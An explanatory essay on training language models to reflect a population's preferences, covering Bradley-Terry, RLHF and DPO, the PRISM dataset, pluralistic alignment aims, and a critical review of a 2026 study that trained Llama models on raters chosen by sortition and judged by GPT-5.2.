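# Aligning language models to the preferences of a whole population: methods, model size and human judges

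## How human preferences train a model, and what "representative" can mean

A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. A model trained only on a large body of existing writing is called a base model. It can continue a document, but it does not reliably do what someone asks. Developers therefore add preference training, in which people called raters compare the model's answers and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. Raters mostly work for pay, through contractors or online platforms.

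The raters whose preferences train a model are seldom a representative sample of any population. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT, an early and influential model trained on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to any broader notion of human values. To address this, researchers have since tried recruiting or reweighting raters to mirror a population, training a model for one demographic group, and changing the training objective when groups disagree. Whether any of these methods can work depends on how a rater's choice changes the model, which takes a little algebra to show.

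### From choices to scores

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks one. The resulting record is a preference pair. To turn a heap of such choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

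$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means a rater prefers the first answer to the second, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.41 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 60%, and a gap of 1.39 raises it to 80%.

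This formula has one $r$ for everyone, so Bradley-Terry cannot distinguish a divided population from a hesitant one. If 60% of people always pick answer A and 40% always pick B, the fitted gap between the answers is 0.41. The gap is the same if every person picks A six times in ten.

### From scores to a changed model

The older way to use the scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Ouyang and colleagues' version, contractors first wrote good answers for the base model to imitate. They then ranked the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

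Left to itself, this last step would drift toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. So the objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, a frozen copy from before the step began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's answers to them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on that difference.

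Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. The objective above has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best achievable model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward in terms of the model itself, plus a term in $Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would be hopeless in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

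$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the answer that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The score $s_i$, where $i$ is $w$ or $l$, measures how far the model has raised or lowered the chance of that answer relative to the reference model. Each training step makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence. The method is simple, takes little compute and has become popular. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes it as the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

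This formula also has no term for the rater. Raters affect the loss only through the pairs they supplied, so a rater who supplied twice as many pairs as another has twice the weight, unless the researchers correct for it.

### The PRISM dataset

Correcting for who the raters are requires knowing who they are, and few public datasets record this. The main exception is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in November and December 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and 1,396 of them rated models. Participants first gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status and country. Each then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on their values, and two on something controversial where they lived.

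Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. To train a model on them, researchers convert the scores into preference pairs, in which an answer scored 80 is preferred to one scored 55.

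Participants wrote their own prompts, so as a rule each set of answers has exactly one rater. That makes the conversations natural, but it blurs comparisons between groups. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, so a difference between old and young ratings may be partly a difference between topics. Kirk and colleagues did find small clusters of near-identical prompts. Seven religious and seven irreligious people had all asked some version of whether God exists. In such clusters people's preferences still differed, so topic is not the whole story. (The answers on offer came from models of late 2023 and may have been too alike to reveal some disagreements.)

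PRISM's pool is far more varied than InstructGPT's, but it does not resemble the population of any country. Half the participants were under 35 and only 7% were 65 or older. About 59% had a university degree, and 65% were white. About 51% called themselves non-religious and another 5% agnostic, whereas about three in ten US adults were religiously unaffiliated in a 2021 Pew Research Center survey. Nearly half the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and none lived in India, China, Nigeria, Brazil or Indonesia. All participants had to be fluent in English and willing to spend 70 minutes on a screen task for £9 an hour.

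The pool includes two samples, one American and one British, that Prolific matched to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. These came closer to the census than the full pool did. After Kirk and colleagues rebalanced them, 230 Americans and 243 Britons remained, but some groups were still off by around seven percentage points, with too many white Americans and too few Britons over 65. The samples were so small that the target for one group, Black women aged 18 to 24, was 0.83 of a person. The balancing did not cover education, income or politics.

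### Three claims in one word

"Representative" can mean that the raters resemble the target population (the people whose preferences the model should reflect), that the model's behaviour matches what that population prefers, or that the population accepts the result after seeing it. Researchers can check the first by counting the raters in each group and the second by examining the model's answers, but they have to ask people about the third.

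The formulas above show why a model trained on the judgments of a perfectly representative sample of people can still fail to match the population's preferences.

Suppose the raters mirror the population perfectly, and 60% of both prefer answer A to answer B. Putting the Bradley-Terry gap into the solution that DPO aims for gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

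A typical setting is $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used when they trained models on raters drawn by lot. At that setting the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 go to the tenth power. If the reference model is indifferent between the two answers, the trained model favours A by about 58 to 1, so a 60/40 public gets a 98/2 model. If the reference model instead started out favouring B by 99 to 1, the same training leaves A at about 37%, and the majority's answer comes out as the minority's. With an indifferent reference model, only $\beta = 1$ would reproduce the 60/40 split. (Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, so these numbers describe where the method is heading. They are not measurements.)

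Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, a model trained on raters who split 51/49 ends up always giving the majority's answer, even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. The researchers replaced the usual penalty with one that encourages the model to spread out its answers, and tested it on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57, so most of the gap remained.

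Strength of feeling also gets lost. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 0.5 and B at 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.58 for B and only 0.30 for A. Suppose also that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to their own values, with value gaps multiplied by 10 to make choices fairly decisive. The majority, whose preference is milder, then picks A 88% of the time, the minority almost always picks B, and A wins about 53% of all comparisons. Training therefore pushes the model toward A, even though its average value is about half that of B.

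Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved a general version of this. In their setup every rater is a fresh random draw from the population, so the raters resemble the population by construction. But RLHF fits a single reward function, that of a "mythical user", to everyone's choices, and in their analysis DPO does the same. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the trained model delivers. With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least roughly the multiplier on value gaps (the 10 in the example). With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in that multiplier or have no bound at all. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a model whose answers no alternative beats in a head-to-head vote. Its distortion is about half the multiplier,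 and no method can guarantee less if each person contributes only one comparison. These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less, but the choice of raters cannot be the cause of the loss in this setup. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that a family of models that fits every individual's choices may fail to fit the choices of the population as a whole.

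Choosing judges who resemble the population still has some value. Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation in which small groups of PRISM participants picked their favourite among the 21 models, and that choice was applied to everyone else. Groups of 100 drawn from the whole US sample mostly chose better than groups of 10, and better than groups of 100 men. However, groups of 100 white participants seemed to pick models with a higher average rating across the whole sample than mixed groups did, while leaving non-white participants worse off, which the average did not show.

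Representing people's preferences does not guarantee that they will accept the result. In the same US data, the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, so choosing it for everyone would still have given most people a model that was not their first choice. Participants also had no say in how companies used their ratings. Sana and colleagues, who favour demographic matching, concede that it is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy.

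### What a model should do with disagreement

Whether a 98/2 model is a failure depends on what it is for. It probably isn't one for a user who wants one good recipe, but it is useless to a researcher who wants to know how the public would answer a survey. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out three aims that a "pluralistic" model might have.

Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views on a question. It is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective or on behalf of a named group. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population gives it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works published up to October 2026, illustrates all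 three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic answer presents the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for no change. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first argues consistently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a distributional model gives them in those proportions.

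Each aim has its own problem. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough for the Overton window, and a careless choice produces false balance. A steerable model may change its answer when the prompt includes the word "conservative" or "Muslim" and still produce a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a changed answer shows only that the prompt had an effect, and that fidelity requires evidence from actual members of the group. Distributional matching is the wrong goal for matters of fact. As Rafailov and colleagues remark, if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time.

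Researchers also have to specify whose views they use as the reference. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a whole population, a country or region, and a demographic subgroup. An average for all US adults and an average for US adults over 65 are different targets, even if both come from the same survey. Combining the three aims with the three kinds of reference group gives nine categories, and only 29 of the 70 works were specific enough to place in at least one. Of the 38 placements, 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. No work in the set tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

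Why the reference group matters so much is easiest to see with numbers. A common measure of mismatch is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of people who give answer $y$ and $Q(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that are $y$. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no answers in common. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to make the distributions agree.

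Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size answering a question with two options. In the first group 80% choose A, and in the second 20% do. When the model answers on behalf of each group, it reverses these figures, choosing A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second.

| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
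| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the first group the distance is half of $|0.8-0.2| + |0.2-0.8|$, which is 0.6, and the distance for the second group is the same. When the groups are pooled, the people and the model both split evenly, so the distance is zero. A study that checked only the national average would give a perfect score to a model that is badly wrong about both groups. The example is hypothetical and does not show how often this happens, but pooled preference training does not prevent it. If these two groups' choices are combined in one dataset, the Bradley-Terry gap between A and B is zero.

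A small distance between the model's answers and people's answers can be misleading even within one group. If people split 70/20/10 over three answers and the model splits 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose. Measuring finer groups and rarer answers could help, but each finer group has fewer people, so its estimate is noisier.

### Four questions for any experiment

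How much an experiment on representative training can show depends on whose preferences were the target, how large the model was, who judged the result, and what the researchers compared it with. InstructGPT is a good test case because its largest version beat GPT-3, the model it started from, in an impressive 85% of comparisons.

The preferences came from contractors following OpenAI's instructions, and the work did not target any particular population. We can therefore infer little about the public at large from the 85% figure.

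Ouyang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters and found that people preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3. Preference training can evidently outweigh a hundredfold difference in size. This comparison doesn't test whether changing the mix of raters has the same effect in small models as in large ones. Experimenters often use small models because they cost less to train.

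The human judges were contractors from the same operation. Those who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which is somewhat reassuring. Many later experiments replace human judges with an automated judge, another language model that ranks the answers, so their results also depend on how closely that model's rankings match people's.

The model's 85% win rate was against plain GPT-3. Against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, it won 71% of comparisons. A model trained on a representative panel's preferences will usually beat an untuned base model, but so will a model trained on almost any raters' preferences. Isolating the effect of representation requires comparing the panel-trained model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of training, but whose preference pairs came from different people.

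## Training on raters drawn by lot to match the US population

In February 2026, Sana and colleagues published an experiment of roughly this kind, using PRISM. They drew lots to pick a panel of raters who together resembled US adults, trained language models on the panel's preferences, and compared them with models trained on PRISM's whole rater pool. At the largest model size they tried, an automated judge preferred the panel-trained model's answers 61.8% of the time. The researchers also trained a model on all the raters, changing only how much each one counted, and it won 52.0% of its comparisons. The two methods have the same training objective on average, so the difference needs explaining.

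### Quotas and lotteries

Sortition means choosing representatives by lot. Today it is mainly used for citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen ordinary people meet to deliberate on a policy question. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 40 organisations were running them in over 25 countries. Two such assemblies led Ireland to legalise same-sex marriage and abortion.

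Organisers usually start by inviting thousands of people at random. Typically only 2% to 5% accept, and some groups, such as college graduates, accept more often than others. Choosing members at random from the volunteers would over-represent those groups in the assembly, so organisers set quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members with each characteristic. For example, a 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women.

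Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. Suppose the volunteers are three graduates (Ana, Ben and Carla) and one non-graduate (Dan), and a panel of two needs one of each. Dan sits on every possible panel, so his chance is 1. Only one graduate can sit on each panel, so the graduates' chances add up to 1. An organiser could meet the quotas by picking Ana every time, but then Ben and Carla would have no chance. LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it gives each graduate a chance of 1/3.

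Real assemblies had a milder version of the lazy organiser's problem. The UK's Sortition Foundation used to select members with an algorithm called LEGACY, which added them one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues compared it with LEXIMIN on data from ten assemblies. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. LEGACY gave the unluckiest volunteer a chance of at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

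Sana and colleagues wanted a panel of 145 from PRISM's 1,394 raters with usable preferences, and there are around $10^{200}$ ways to choose one, far too many to check individually. However, a lottery over a fairly small collection of panels can be as fair as any lottery over all of them. LEXIMIN starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and computes the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats until no panel helps. On a 2017 laptop, this took between one second and 67 minutes for the ten assemblies.

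Sana and colleagues set quotas on seven attributes, including religion, for which they used survey figures because the US census has none. They left some ambiguous categories without a quota. Each group's number of seats could differ from its target by up to 10% of that target. For example, a group that makes up 20% of adults would have a target of 29 of the 145 seats and could hold anywhere from 27 to 31. The panel they drew met every quota, and its largest deviation from the population was 4.4 percentage points.

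That is a closer match, on more attributes, than PRISM's own US sample. But the quotas apply to each attribute separately, so a panel that is half women and half graduates could consist entirely of female graduates and male non-graduates. PRISM also did not recruit its participants by random invitation. Quotas can correct a surplus of young graduates in the pool, but not differences between young graduates who take online surveys and those who don't.

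The panel's members also rated answers alone and never met, so they did not deliberate, which is the purpose of an assembly. Even for assemblies that do meet, *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) describes it as "still quite unexplored" whether representative panels' decisions reflect the population's overall preferences.

### The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel

Sana and colleagues use the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they draw a single panel and train the model only on that panel's preference pairs. For the Soft Panel, they keep all the raters and weight each by their chance of being drawn.

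To keep prolific raters from counting for more, both schemes average each rater's loss before combining raters:

$$L_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}_i} \ell_j(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of $N_i$ pairs that rater $i$ supplied, and $\ell_j(\theta)$ is the DPO loss on pair $j$. The Hard Panel's objective is the plain average over the $k$ members of the panel $S$, and the Soft Panel's is a weighted average over everyone:

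$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hard}}(\theta; S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i p_i L_i(\theta)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is rater $i$'s inclusion probability, the chance that the lottery puts them on the panel.

To see how the two are related, let $m_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ is on the panel and 0 otherwise. The average of $m_i$ over the lottery is $p_i$. Every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the $m_i$ always add up to $k$, and therefore the $p_i$ add up to $k$ as well. Averaging the Hard Panel's objective over all the panels that the lottery might draw gives

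$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hard}}(\theta; S)\big] = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_i m_i L_i(\theta)\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i L_i(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}}(\theta)$$

The last step uses the fact that $k$ is the sum of the $p_i$.

In the four-person example, the inclusion probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which add up to 2, the size of the panel. Dividing each by 2 gives each graduate a sixth of the training weight and Dan half. Averaging over the three possible two-person panels gives the same shares. Non-graduates now have the influence the quotas were meant to give them, but Dan holds all of it. If he dislikes bullet points, the model will be trained as if non-graduates in general dislike them.

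Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb, due to Leslie Kish, for what uneven weights cost. The effective number of people in a weighted sample is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective number is $4 / (4/3) = 3$, so the four volunteers provide about as much information as three equally weighted ones. No probability exceeds 1, so $\sum_i p_i^2$ is at most $\sum_i p_i = k$, and the effective number is never less than $k$. By this measure, a Soft Panel built from a lottery for 145 seats always uses at least as many people's opinions as the Hard Panel.

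The equality holds on average over panels, so a model trained on any single Hard Panel may learn something quite different. Still, if demographic balance were all that mattered, a typical Hard Panel should do about as well as the Soft Panel, or slightly worse because it has fewer people.

Sana and colleagues trained on preference pairs in small batches. To keep the updates at a normal size, they divided each pair's weight by the total weight in its batch instead of the total across all raters, which weakens the weighting. In a batch of one pair, the weight would cancel out and every rater would count the same. The reported training figures imply batches of about 33 pairs, so the effect was probably small.

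### What the researchers compared

The researchers started from Meta's open-weight Llama models with one billion, three billion and eight billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B). They chose base models because chat versions have already been trained on other raters' preferences, which would make it hard to isolate the new raters' effect.

At each size they compared five models. One was the untouched base model. The others trained on the full PRISM pool, on PRISM's US sample, on the Hard Panel, and on the Soft Panel. All four trained models received 3,538 updates, enough to go through the full pool's data twice. The smaller datasets had to be reused many more times to fill the same number of updates:

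| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Average uses of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |

Sana and colleagues used an existing list of 75 principles for AI behaviour as their standard of what Americans want. About 1,000 US adults had helped to write this "constitution" for an earlier project. It was a sensible choice because the principles came from people outside PRISM, so a model can't do well just by learning its raters' quirks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all. Each of the five models answered every question, and GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers from best to worst. It did this five times per question, shuffling the answers each time, which produced 15,000 rankings.

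For the 8B models, the main win rates were:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Panel against full pool | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% |
| Hard Panel against full pool | 61.8% | 60.2% to 63.4% |
| Hard Panel against US sample | 57.6% | 56.1% to 59.2% |

The order of the five models was the same at every size, with the Hard Panel first, then the US sample, the Soft Panel, the full pool and the base model. Sana and colleagues also combined the rankings in six different ways, and all six gave this order at 8B. That rules out a fluke of the counting method, but all six reprocess the same 15,000 rankings, so they do not amount to six separate confirmations. (Two of them, the Borda and Copeland scores, are the same quantity on different scales here.)

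The Borda score is the easiest to interpret. An answer gets one point for each answer ranked below it, so the best of five gets 4 points and the worst gets 0. A model's score is its average over all the rankings, and the five models' scores always average 2. Dividing a model's score by 4 gives its average win rate against the other four models. The 8B Hard Panel model scored 2.459, an average win rate of 61.5%.

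### Whether the advantage grows with model size

In the abstract of the February version, Sana and colleagues reported that the panels' advantage grows as models get larger. If so, that would matter a good deal, since the models most people use are far larger than 8B. The Borda scores make it possible to check:

| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.328 | 2.393 | 2.459 |
| US sample | 2.171 | 2.151 | 2.118 |
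| Soft Panel | 1.880 | 1.882 | 2.006 |
| Full pool | 1.842 | 1.837 | 1.930 |
| Base model | 1.779 | 1.737 | 1.488 |

Whether the advantage grows depends on which rows one subtracts:

| Gap in Borda score | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Panel minus full pool | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| Hard Panel minus US sample | 0.157 | 0.242 | 0.341 |
| Hard Panel minus full pool | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.529 |
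| US sample minus full pool | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.188 |

Sana and colleagues plotted the first two gaps, and both rise. The other two also compare raters who were meant to resemble Americans with raters who were not, but the Hard Panel's lead over the full pool rises and then falls, and the US sample's lead falls by more than 40%.

The researchers also reported an average panel advantage, the mean score of the Hard and Soft Panels minus the mean score of the full pool and the US sample. It rises from about 0.10 at 1B to 0.14 at 3B and 0.21 at 8B. But this measure groups the US sample with the unrepresentative full pool, so the sample's falling score contributes to the rise. If the US sample is instead averaged with the two panels and compared with the full pool, the advantage is 0.28 at 1B, 0.31 at 3B and 0.26 at 8B, with no clear trend.

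Even the Soft Panel's growing lead is weaker evidence than it looks. Each score has an interval of about 0.02 either way, so the increase from 0.038 to 0.045 could easily be noise, and the trend depends on the 8B model. That model is from Llama 3.1 instead of 3.2, so it differs from the others in more than size.

The Borda gap between two models also depends on how each does against the other models. At 8B, the Soft Panel model leads the full-pool model by 0.076. Its head-to-head record of 52.0% to 48.0% accounts for 0.040 of that lead, and the rest comes from doing slightly better against the other three models. The gap could therefore widen with model size even if their head-to-head record stayed the same.

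So the results support the claim that the Hard Panel beats the full pool by a similar margin at all three model sizes, but not that the margin would grow in larger models.

### Why the smallest dataset won

The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel have the same objective on average, but at 8B the Hard Panel's Borda score is 0.453 higher than the Soft Panel's. This gap is six times the Soft Panel's lead over the full pool at 8B, and more than eleven times at the smaller sizes. Demographic weighting is unlikely to be the main reason for the Hard Panel's gain, because the Soft Panel had much the same weighting and gained little.

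The trained models that used fewer pairs ranked higher. The best used 5,737 pairs, the second 9,541, and the last two 57,750 each. At every model size, the two models trained on few raters beat the two trained on many. They also saw each pair more often, 20 times for the best model and 12 for the second, compared with twice for the other two.

Sana and colleagues noticed that the small datasets had changed their models more. They measured how far each 8B model's parameters had moved from the base model during training, relative to the size of the parameters. The Hard Panel model had moved by 0.275%, compared with 0.240% for the full pool. They then retrained the Hard Panel and US sample models with fewer updates so that the distances matched. The order of the five models stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over the full pool shrank only from 0.529 to 0.497. The US sample model had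 originally moved furthest, by 0.291%, but came second, which is further evidence that the distance moved does not explain the ranking.

This check makes it unlikely that one model won simply because it was trained more. But the retrained Hard Panel model still saw each pair about 12 or 13 times over its 2,200 updates. Two models can also change by the same amount in different ways, with one learning a little from many people and the other learning a few people's preferences very thoroughly.

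The 1B results make demographic explanations especially hard to believe. Training on the full pool raised the Borda score by only 0.063 over the base model, while training on the Hard Panel raised it by 0.549. For demographics to explain this, the mix of raters would have to matter several times more than whether the model had any preference training at all. A more mundane possibility is that two passes through the data barely taught the smallest model to hold a conversation, and that 20 passes through a tenth of the data taught it more. GPT-5.2's judgments would then reflect fluency. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that base models can be less fluent in chat and say they interpret the scores as relative changes, but those changes could also reflect one model gaining more fluency than another.

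If larger models need less repetition, this explanation also fits the US sample's shrinking lead. It is still a guess, because it fits the Hard Panel's steady lead over the full pool less well and the researchers matched the distances only at 8B.

A fairly simple way to test whether representation explains the Hard Panel's 62 to 38 win over the full pool would be to train on 145 PRISM raters drawn at random, ignoring demographics, for the same number of updates. If the random panel won by the same margin, representation would not be the explanation. If it won only half its comparisons with the full pool, the case for the Hard Panel would be strong. None of the five models in the February study provides this comparison. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the study prepared for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, adds tests of panel size,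 other ways to weight raters and the training gradients, but its abstract mentions no random panel of equal size. Varying the panel's size could help separate the effect of repetition from that of representation, but isolating the effect of the quotas requires a panel without them. The February experiments each ran on a single GPU, so the missing comparison should not be expensive.

The Soft Panel avoids most of this trouble because it used the same raters, pairs and number of passes as the full pool, so its 52.0% is the better guide to what demographic weighting achieved. But some of the two-point edge may come from reducing the influence of the most prolific raters. The Soft Panel weights each rater equally before applying the demographic weights, whereas Sana and colleagues describe the full-pool model simply as unweighted.

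### One draw of the lottery

The researchers trained on only one Hard Panel, and a different lottery draw would have produced a different one. This matters more if panels of that size vary a lot, as they seem to in PRISM. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and had them collectively rank the 21 models, support was spread fairly evenly across the top ten, and the group's favorite depended heavily on who was drawn. A panel of 145 with quotas should vary less, but nobody has measured by how much.

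The agreement across model sizes doesn't show that the result would hold with a different draw of raters, because Sana and colleagues list only one Hard Panel dataset. If the draw for that dataset happened to include unusually careful raters, all three models would have benefited.

The intervals in the results don't include this uncertainty. The researchers computed them by repeatedly resampling the judge's rankings or the test questions and measuring how much the scores moved. This shows how much the result might change with other questions of the same sort, but not with another panel or another training run on the same panel. The intervals for the Borda scores are too narrow even for that purpose, because they treat the five rankings of each question as independent. If the five always agreed, the correct intervals would be about 2.2 times as wide. The intervals for the win rates don't have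 this problem, because the researchers resampled whole questions to compute them.

Sana and colleagues offer two hypotheses for future work on why their lottery might pick better raters than PRISM's US sample. LEXIMIN avoids giving anyone a near-zero chance of selection, which could protect people with rare combinations of characteristics from exclusion. It also gives demographically identical people the same chance, which could limit the influence of any one eccentric rater.

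I doubt either can explain the Hard Panel's lead, because both are properties of the lottery and the Hard Panel is only one draw from it. A person with a 5% chance of selection was most likely not selected, and an eccentric who was selected counts as much as anyone else on the panel. Any benefit from them should have been greatest for the Soft Panel, which uses the probabilities themselves. Evidence from citizens' assemblies also fits the first hypothesis poorly. The people to whom LEGACY gave almost no chance of selection had many characteristics that were over-represented among the volunteers. In the one assembly where Flanigan and colleagues checked how well the panels covered combinations of characteristics, LEGACY and LEXIMIN did about equally well.

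### A US panel from outside the US

Only 56 of the 145 people on the "US" panel were in the United States, while 27 were in the United Kingdom and 62 were elsewhere. The quotas did not include country, so a religious, married Briton in their fifties could take a place meant for an American with the same traits. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise, since PRISM has too few Americans to fill so many quotas easily. They suggest that future work draw panels strictly from the US when there is enough data.

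The compromise is probably not harmless, because nationality seems to matter in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. Llama-7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. Conversation topics also varied, with Americans asking about abortion more often than participants in any other region.

Choosing raters in PRISM also means choosing topics. Kirk and colleagues found, for example, that women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and that Black participants discussed climate change less than white participants. Changing the panel therefore changes the conversations a model is trained on, and the model may improve on some of the constitution's principles for that reason alone. Even a random-panel comparison would not fully separate the effect of the raters'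 preferences from the effect of their topics.

The comparison with PRISM's US sample gave an odd result. Everyone in that sample was recruited in the United States, yet the Hard Panel, which was 39% American, beat it 57.6% of the time on a test built from principles that Americans had chosen. Education, religion and the other extra quotas may matter more than living in the country, or the smaller dataset may have won again for reasons unrelated to who was in it. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because the Hard Panel differed from the US sample in quotas, nationality, size and amount of repetition all at once.

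### One model as author and judge

GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers, so every result depends on its interpretation of 75 fairly abstract principles. Nobody asked any Americans whether they preferred the Hard Panel model's answers. Sana and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 for several known faults in its judging. They compared its five rankings of the answers to each question using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.776, so two rankings of the same answers put about 89% of pairs in the same order on average.

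The judge also showed little bias toward particular positions. With five answers, each position should produce the winner 20% of the time, and the actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. Shuffling the order spreads this bias evenly over the five models.

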